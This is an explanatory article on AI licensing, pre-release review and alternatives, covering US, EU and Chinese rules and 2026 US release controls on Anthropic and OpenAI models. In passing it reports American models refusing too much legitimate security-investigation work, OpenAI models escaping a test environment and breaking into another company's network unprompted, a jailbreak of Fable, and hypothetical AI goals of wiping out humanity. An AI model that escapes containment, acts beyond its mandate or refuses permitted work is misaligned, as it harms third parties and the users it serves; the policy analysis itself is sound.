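# Alternatives to licensing and pre-release review of AI

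## What are licensing and pre-release review, and what are the alternatives?

AI licensing legally requires a company to get a government's permission before it trains or releases an AI model. Pre-release review is a looser term for a government, or a body acting for it, examining a model before the public can use it, with or without the power to block its release. Both mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Drugs, airliners and nuclear power stations already need similar government permission, but most software does not.

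*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for treating AI more like a drug than like ordinary software. The white paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gave three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can arise in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its release. And once a model's trained parameters are stolen or deliberately released, copies spread and can't be recalled. All three are reasons to act before harm occurs (ex ante), because acting afterwards (ex post) may be too late to repair it.

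### How a licence would work

A licensing law needs a test for which projects require permission. The most popular candidate is the amount of computing power used in training. Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the 10²⁵ threshold in European law. The developer knows both numbers before training starts, so a regulator can apply the rule before the model exists.

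Computing power is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial filter, since better data or a new algorithm can produce the same capabilities with less computing power. A trigger based on capabilities targets the danger directly, but it can apply only after someone has built and tested the model. A third option is to base the trigger on company size. California's frontier AI law of 2025, which requires transparency and creates no licence, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups those duties, even if they build a dangerous model.

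A law could require licences at several stages of AI development. Smith (2024) gives an example in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a frontier model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. A simpler law could require one licence with conditions for every stage, or only a release licence, with the agency looking back at how the company trained the model.

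For approval to train a model, a developer would hand over mostly evidence about security and planning: who can access the model's parameters, how the company guards against insiders, and what risks it assessed before training began. For approval to release it, the developer would mainly submit test results. The developer or outside experts try to get the model to behave dangerously, for instance by helping with a biological weapon, and the developer then has to show that it fixed the problems they found. Smith would also require tests at intervals during training, and monitoring after release. The value of a licence would depend on the quality of these tests, and Smith conceded that the science behind them was in its infancy and that leading developers were still discovering new capabilities in models they had already released.

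A licensing system also needs someone to judge applications. For the United States, Smith considered the Commerce Department, which had experience with export controls and AI reporting rules; the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and supercomputers; and a new agency. None was an obvious choice, because most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities. An agency that relies on the companies for expertise is at risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

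Refusal sounds simple, but the standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed had four outcomes, and only one of them was a flat no:

- A model with no severe risk goes out with no extra restrictions.
- A model that leaves testers unsure goes out under close watch, perhaps for 12 months.
- A model with some severe risks and some safe uses goes out with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers or a ban on certain applications.
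- A model with severe risks that nobody can reliably reduce stays unreleased. The developer guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

Their example of the last was an assistant able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own.

A company that is refused permission to release a model can still use it for its own work (internal deployment), and a thief can still steal it. This is the main reason for licensing development as well as release, and there are precedents. American law requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections. Revoking a licence after release works for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but does little about an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

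### Registration, disclosure, testing, review, approval

People use the word "licensing" for schemes of very different strength. The differences come down to what the government can do before release.

| Scheme | What the developer does | What the government can do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives its name and basic facts about the model | Know that the model exists |
| Disclosure | Publishes or hands over documents and test results | Read them and ask questions |
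| Voluntary testing | Lets outsiders examine the model, if it chooses | Advise |
| Mandatory review | Must open the model to examination | Examine it, and block it only if the law adds that power |
| Approval | Must run the required tests and obtain permission | Refuse |

The last row is approval regulation, the system used for new drugs. It is the strictest form of licensing, since other licences can depend on a company's general practices without an official ruling on any particular model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 belonged in the second row because it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but not to get anyone's permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

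### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered American politics at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first proposed a federal agency that would license projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He then proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

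Pressed by Senator Mazie Hirono, Altman said the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), not for the models of the day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any deployment to something like a hundred million people. The developer would make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge it. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred that existing agencies enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

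The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed that July, and it is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It presents licensing as the strongest of several options, after voluntary certification and a supervisor with the power to fine. They thought a licence was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where weaker measures looked inadequate, and said that requiring one for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They were firmer about what developers should do under any of these regimes: assess risks, let outside experts examine their models, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and reassess as new information arrives.

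In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would have an independent oversight body license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit it. The text does not require an official to review a model's results and approve its release, so in the table above it counts as company licensing without product approval.

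The framework did not become law. In May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate again and urged senators to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. In 2026, the US government returned to the subject with a different approach, adopting release controls.

### What Europe and China require before release

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and is mostly not a licensing law, though it is often described as one. It bans nine practices. The newest ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect this December. The next tier is high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applicants' CVs as examples.

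Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements), sign a declaration that it does, attach the CE mark also used on toys and appliances and, for most of the uses on the Act's list, enter the system in an EU database. In the amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas of use. In the eighth, biometrics such as face recognition, a provider may do so only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. The Act comes closest to a government licence when the biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, because a public authority then takes the notified body's place. AI inside products that have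 their own safety law, such as machinery, goes through that law's procedure.

Almost none of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, now gives the dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards did not exist. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to take effect three days later, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines.

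Frontier models come under a separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. It does not need anyone's permission under these articles. In the table's terms, Europe has registration and disclosure for frontier models, plus a duty to test. Its formal pre-market check applies to particular uses of AI, and providers mostly carry it out themselves.

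China's system is nearer to approval. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. A service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Although this is formally a filing, officials test the model themselves, and companies wait to clear the process before they open a chatbot to the public. Under technical guidance from February 2024, the developer draws at least 1,000 test questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political or social, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The strictest of these regimes therefore mainly checks what a model will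 say, whereas Altman's proposed tests were meant to check whether a model could escape its developer's control.

### The alternatives

Post-market rules let a product go on sale, but its maker must then report incidents, and a regulator can order it to fix faults or recall the product. Liability leaves enforcement to the people harmed, who can sue the developer. Under negligence, they win if the developer took too little care, while under strict liability the developer must pay however careful it was. Insurance builds on liability, because an insurer that must cover the damages has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices.

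Private auditors could do the technical work of a licensing agency. The legal form now under discussion is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government recognises to assess AI systems or developers. Market pressure comes from customers who refuse to buy a model they distrust, from investors, and from promises a company would be embarrassed to break. Competition could lead several rival developers to check one another, so that no single system or firm becomes too powerful to resist. In public deliberation, a selected group of ordinary people studies an issue, discusses it and reaches conclusions that guide companies or governments.

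Few people treat licensing and pre-release review as incompatible with the alternatives. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework combined licensing with a right to sue, and Marcus wanted recall powers as well as pre-release review.

### Two meanings of control, and four questions

Supporters of nearly every approach say that it keeps AI under human control, but they can mean two different things. The first is that people can correct or stop an AI system. Losing this kind of control means that a system acts against people's intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Anderljung and colleagues define a related property, controllability, as the extent to which a model "reliably does what its user or developer intends". The second meaning is that no small group of companies or officials holds the power over AI. A fully controllable model could still obey one company or ministry in everything, which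 would not be human control in this second sense.

Making dangerous AI systems easier to stop can conflict with spreading power widely. A strict licence might help with the first but leave the technology to the few firms able to get one. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made that objection in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), where he called a licence a "golden ticket". Open-weight release spreads power widely, but nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

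The approaches differ in who acts, when, on what information, and with what power to stop a system. Under approval regulation, an agency acts before release, using tests the developer has run, and it can refuse approval. Under liability, an injured person acts after the harm, using documents that a court can force the developer to produce. This may be better information than any regulator had before release, but it comes too late to prevent the harm, and the usual remedy is money. Timing matters most when nobody could undo the harm or pay for it. Information matters under every approach, since an agency that sees only a developer's summary of its own tests may act early but know too little to judge the system well. The power to stop a system is often more limited than it appears. If an auditor with no legal backing withholds a certificate, the developer can release the system anyway, and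 a customer who leaves deprives the developer of only that customer's money.

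## What is the case against licensing, and how did US release controls work in 2026?

In the summer of 2026 the US government decided when the public could use two companies' newest models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The episode is relevant to objections critics of licensing had raised for years: that regulators know too little, that review favours big companies, that delay itself does harm, that officials will abuse the power, and that the Constitution forbids licensing.

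### The main objections

Developers know more about their models than officials do. They hold the training records, employ the people who can interpret them, and use a model internally before anyone outside sees it. In remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, said the Trump administration had hired none of the experts needed for this work and was running an "almost vibes-based system".

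A drug regulator can review a new compound without knowing more about it than its maker does, because it makes the company run trials and then checks the results. Governments also know some things developers don't, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks. Some of the necessary skill already exists. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given it models for testing before release since 2024. The weak point of this reply is that the tests themselves are still immature.

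Review also tends to cost a small company about as much as a large one. If an application cost $20 million (an invented figure), it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Exempting smaller projects solves most of this problem, but does little to limit large companies' influence on the rules. Officials learn good practice from the companies they examine, and may write the largest companies' habits into the rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects regulatory capture from any agency that decides when a model is safe enough to release. The events of 2026 are poor evidence for that, since the two companies that officials held back were both market leaders.

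Then there is delay. A month of review is a month without the model, and if the model would have helped someone find a drug or repair a security flaw, people are worse off whom nobody can name. An official who approves a dangerous product can expect public blame, so officials have a reason to be slow. The trade-off can be written down. Let B be the value to the public of having the model a month earlier, H the cost of a disaster it might cause, p the probability of that disaster without review, and q the chance that review would prevent it. A month's review is worth having when

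q × p × H > B.

If B is $2 billion, H is $1 trillion and q is one in four, p has to exceed 0.8%. These numbers are made up. Supporters of licensing think p and H are large, and for irreversible harm H may have no sensible upper limit. Critics tend to think q is small, because a regulator that can't judge a model imposes the whole delay and prevents very little harm. The formula leaves out one benefit of delay, that it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the model. It also leaves out foreign competition. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, warned that American limits on release could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

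Officials who can refuse a model's release can use that power to bargain with its developer. The James Madison Institute worried about officials holding models "hostage for political concessions", for instance by asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, imagined a government giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Supporters of licensing answer that a statute can require published reasons, deadlines and access to the courts. They can add that a government without a licensing law still has plenty of ways to hurt a company, and events in 2026 support that claim.

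The free-speech objection comes from American constitutional law, under which it is much harder to justify stopping speech in advance than punishing it afterwards. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules, and the appeal never produced a final ruling. The panel had also relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, which is harder to argue about a model's billions of numerical parameters.

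A licence that depends on whether a model can break into computer networks looks more like regulation of a tool than of an opinion. Even for plain expression, the Supreme Court allows licensing under narrow conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a state's procedure for licensing films but described what a lawful one would need: a short deadline, a censor who must go to court to stop a film, and a prompt ruling by a judge. An AI law could copy those features. The law would be much harder to defend in court if officials used it to change a model's political answers, which is close to what China's filing system does.

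### Why a model is not much like a drug

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the approval regulation used for drugs would suit frontier AI badly if regulators simply copied it.

One difficulty with licensing AI is defining the product. A drug is a specific compound given at a specific dose for a specific illness, and pharmacies sell the same version that was tested in the trial. An AI developer can alter a model every few weeks. Customers retrain it on their own data, connect it to the internet or run many copies together, and any of these may give it abilities that no one tested. A regulator has to choose between approving each combination, which is unworkable, and approving the model alone, even though tests of it may reveal little about the system people use. The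 work is also spread over several companies. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the service, while a drug application has a single sponsor who is responsible for it.

The second problem Carpenter and Ezell raise is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can attach a probability to the harm. Drug trials deal with risks that can be estimated. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation works because future patients resemble the ones in the trial. Three thousand failed attempts to get round an AI model's safeguards give no such bound, because the next attacker will try something different and, if it works, tell others.

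The third problem is that an AI system can harm people who never used it, and one copy may be enough. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the people who take it, so a regulator can approve it for a few patients and watch the results. In a letter included in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five senators wrote that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. Because this happened during testing, a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

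Carpenter and Ezell still considered approval regulation plausible for AI in the future. They expected better evaluation methods, and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of the difficulties. That suggests collecting incident reports and test results first, and requiring approval once the government has some idea of what the tests predict. The United States did not follow this order.

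### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of hacking skill. The Trump administration had opposed AI licensing until then, but in May Kevin Hassett, one of the president's senior economic advisers, compared the checks it was considering to drug approval. In an early draft of an executive order, the administration asked companies for 90 days of access to new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In the version that President Trump signed on 2 June, it asked for up to 30 days.

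The text of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is milder than much of the later commentary would suggest. It gave agencies 60 days to do two things about frontier models. They had to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

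- A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- It may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- It may work with the government to choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore run up to a limited release to selected organisations, and the order sets no waiting period before public release. On paper, the testing is voluntary, since the order creates no penalty for staying out and no power to refuse a release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

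Analysts immediately saw gaps in the order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, noted that companies could decline to take part, that officials might define covered models narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a new act of Congress or an existing statutory power, and that the order invoked no such power. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department invoked an existing statutory power.

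### Fable goes offline, and GPT-5.6 waits

On Friday 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

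The government's reasons for the controls emerged gradually. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold back the release and failed to persuade it, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They then learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and feared that it would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking capabilities. Amazon had apparently reported the jailbreak. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said that officials had tested the model and assured the company it was safe, and that the government later justified the controls with verbal evidence and no expert report.

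Private negotiations followed. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned with tighter safeguards and, according to the Cato Institute, switched users to weaker models more often than before.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it began with a preview for a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a message to users, and the company said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, though no published rule had required OpenAI to wait for approval.

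Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, so it is hard to blame the damage on slowness. In the Fable case, the damage came from surprise, because companies had already built the model into their work when it became unavailable and couldn't know when it would return. The five senators argued that customers would protect themselves by turning to Chinese models, and noted that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. One share price is weak evidence. Their stronger example is the company that OpenAI's models broke into, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, although the senators feared that secret government standards would push developers to overcorrect.

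### The hidden framework and the bills in Congress

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it when CBS News asked about it on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

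Congress had meanwhile begun to write alternatives. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers of dangerous models give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the NSA could only offer guidance under this bill. A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but one that handed over its model and ignored the advice could release it on schedule. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

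Warner's second attempt was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. It would also require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

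On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, wanted a role for "independent judges", and insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with senators from both parties. His objection shows only that the bill lacked unanimous support, as nearly every contested bill does, and not how a vote would have gone. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, published an article the same day calling for mandatory testing before release.

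Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House that day and signed a voluntary accord with them. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its report is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) says the task force will recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers, so it may well not address whether a statute is needed. Its charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats but also warns against "overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton had already rejected a coordinated slowdown, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the group will consult consumers, religious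 organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican among its sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have models tested before internal use and before release. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. One of Cruz's conditions was that federal law override stronger state laws, which none of the three bills would do.

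### Was it licensing?

The White House describes the arrangement as cooperation. Its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. When reporters asked Trump in September why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

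Hardly anyone outside the administration accepted that account. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, had argued when the order came out that it really created a compulsory approval system. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), he took the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

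The Cato Institute called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and judged it worse than a formal one, although Cato also considers FDA-style approval of AI "deeply flawed". It reasoned that the FDA at least works under an act of Congress, has to tie its decisions to specific risks, and gives companies a way to challenge them. The Center for American Progress, on the left, also saw a licensing system. It thought the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it objected to one president holding this power in secret, particularly one already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying to label the company a "supply chain risk" since February.

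Both think tanks asked Congress for a statute, but they want different amounts of regulation. The Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The Cato Institute wants rules that apply only to significant risks.

"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 case better than the Fable case. OpenAI told the government its plans, held back at the government's request and launched widely once officials agreed, which was approval in practice, though not in law. Anthropic released its models without permission, and the government then used a trade rule to pull them, which is closer to a recall. The Cato Institute concluded that companies refusing the voluntary tests would probably face retaliation, but Anthropic says it had let officials test the model. It had refused a request to wait. Two cases in one month aren't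 enough to establish how the system treats other companies. In December, Hashim and colleagues still regarded government approval as the administration's approach in practice, and described the MONITOR Act as formalising it.

### Which faults would a statute cure?

Much of what went wrong in June came from secrecy and improvisation, and a published law could have prevented it. Other faults would remain under any licensing system.

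| Fault | What happened in 2026 | Would a statute fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown standard | Neither company could look up what made a model safe enough | Mostly, if it requires published criteria |
| No reasons or appeal | Anthropic had to negotiate in private | Yes, if it requires written reasons and court review |
| Wrong legal tool | A rule about foreigners shut out everyone | Yes, with a power aimed at release itself |
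| Retaliation | Officials acted against a company they were already fighting | In part |
| Too few experts and weak tests | Officials tested Fable, and a jailbreak then alarmed them | No, this takes money, staff and research |
| Delay | 18 days for Fable, 12 for GPT-5.6 | No, though it could set a limit |
| Harm before release | OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing | Only if it covers internal use |

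A statute could make delays longer, since Warner's 45 days are more than either company waited in June. But the delay would be predictable, so a developer could plan for it and warn its customers.

No public evidence settles whether officials acted against Anthropic because they feared the jailbreak or in retaliation against a company they disliked, and the secrecy is the reason nobody can tell. Requiring written reasons and judicial review would make a bad motive easier to expose, but even under a good statute, an agency could still ask a disfavoured company for one more test. The Cato Institute makes this complaint about the FDA. A licensing law would also have to limit the government's other tools, because a government that lost a licensing case could go back to export controls the next day. The Center for American Progress recognised this problem and asked that disclosure and judicial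 review apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses.

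## Should rules apply to research, models, companies or uses?

The June executive order, Warner's bills and Europe's 10²⁵ threshold all single out certain AI models. Some of the best-known opponents of licensing think models are the wrong target. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, want governments to regulate products and applications but leave research and development free. Others would regulate the companies. What to regulate is a separate question from how strictly to regulate it, since a government could require a licence for a hiring tool but only ask a frontier developer for documents.

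### The case for leaving research free

LeCun has held this view since at least 2021, when he told the news agency AFP that he favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (The Star, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, 2021). Two years later he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he also accused supporters of such rules of wanting regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety". He thinks existing rules already cover industry well. In an interview quoted in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he pointed out that companies using AI in a strictly regulated field will have to follow that field's rules.

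Yann LeCun told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that when developers share models openly, outsiders can find and fix faults in them, and small firms can build on models they could not afford to train. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away, so the argument suited his employer. But he also welcomed work with regulators on transparency and on standards for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and he accepted that some models should stay closed.

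Ng gave a more detailed version in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI in late 2023, where he compared AI to the electric motor. A motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application. Engineers can list what might go wrong with a blender, but nobody can do that for motors in general. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower one, yet either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so Ng considers horsepower a poor measure of danger, and he thinks the same of a model's size. He would scale the rules to what an application does and how many people it reaches, requiring more transparency from a chatbot with 100 million users than from a research project with 100.

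Ng thinks some existing rules rightly target applications of AI. In his letter *Keep Open Source Free*, he praised how the EU's AI Act treats software that sorts job applications, but criticised its reporting duties for developers of general-purpose models. In his 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he backed a White House proposal for federal law to override state laws that limit AI development, but let states keep enforcing their general consumer protection laws. The blog post *How should AI be regulated?* lists Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, among those who would also regulate applications.

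The motor analogy is imperfect because a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, while a general-purpose model can help a hacker through an ordinary chat window. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, made a similar point in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", and that regulating a chatbot's uses one at a time is a "losing game of whac-a-mole" because nobody can count them.

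Ng's answer is that the catastrophes people fear from the technology itself are too unlikely to regulate for. He illustrated this with a calculation about human extinction over the next century. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to catch it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gets the means to do it at less than 1 in 100:

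1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

He called the example hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, the systems meant to raise the alarm may have the same flaw as the rogue one. Changing the last two numbers to 1 in 10 makes the total 1 in 100,000. Extinction is also an odd test for whether research needs rules, because governments regulate many activities that could not cause it.

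### One model, a hiring tool and a cyberattack

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. It turns out to mark down older people. A criminal also bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The table gives typical duties under each kind of rule.

| Target | What triggers the rule | Hiring tool | Cyberattack |
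|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A training run or a risky experiment | The software firm and the employer owe nothing | The developer must contain its tests and guard the model against theft, but owes nothing over later misuse by customers |
| Model | Computing power or capability above a set level | The developer must test the model, though probably not for age bias in hiring | The developer must test for hacking ability and add safeguards |
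| Company | The developer's size or spending | The software firm and the employer are too small to be covered | The developer must manage hacking risks across all its models, released or not |
| Use | A listed purpose, such as hiring | The software firm and the employer must check for discrimination | The criminal has broken the law, and the developer owes nothing |

Use-based rules work best for the hiring tool. Whether it treats older people unfairly depends on the job, the applicants and the software firm's instructions, none of which the developer sees. For the cyberattack, use-based rules add little to existing criminal law, and the criminal may be abroad. Only the developer can strengthen the safeguards for every user at once, provided it hasn't released the model's parameters.

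Ng expects defenders to have the advantage, because a flaw that AI makes easier to find is also easier to fix. He sees one realistic danger, a strong attacker targeting a weak defender, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank. A hospital would be in much the same position. He proposes public and private investment in AI-enabled defences, which would not change the developer's duties.

### How use-based rules can be heavy and still miss the danger

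Dean Ball, who later called the June order a compulsory approval system, opposes licensing, but he doesn't think regulating uses is enough either. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed private certification of developers and accepted that governments should punish people who commit fraud with AI. But he objected that many laws described as use-based instead require companies to fill in paperwork before anyone has come to harm, on top of the laws those companies already follow.

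Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, examined one such bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. Developers, distributors and business users would all have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it took in small steps on the way to the final choice. A company advertising a vacancy on social media might have owed an assessment of the site's algorithm, because the algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. A manager who drafted the job description with a chatbot might have owed one too. (Ball and Ramakrishnan's imaginary employer is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted,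 but a larger employer would have had the same problem.)

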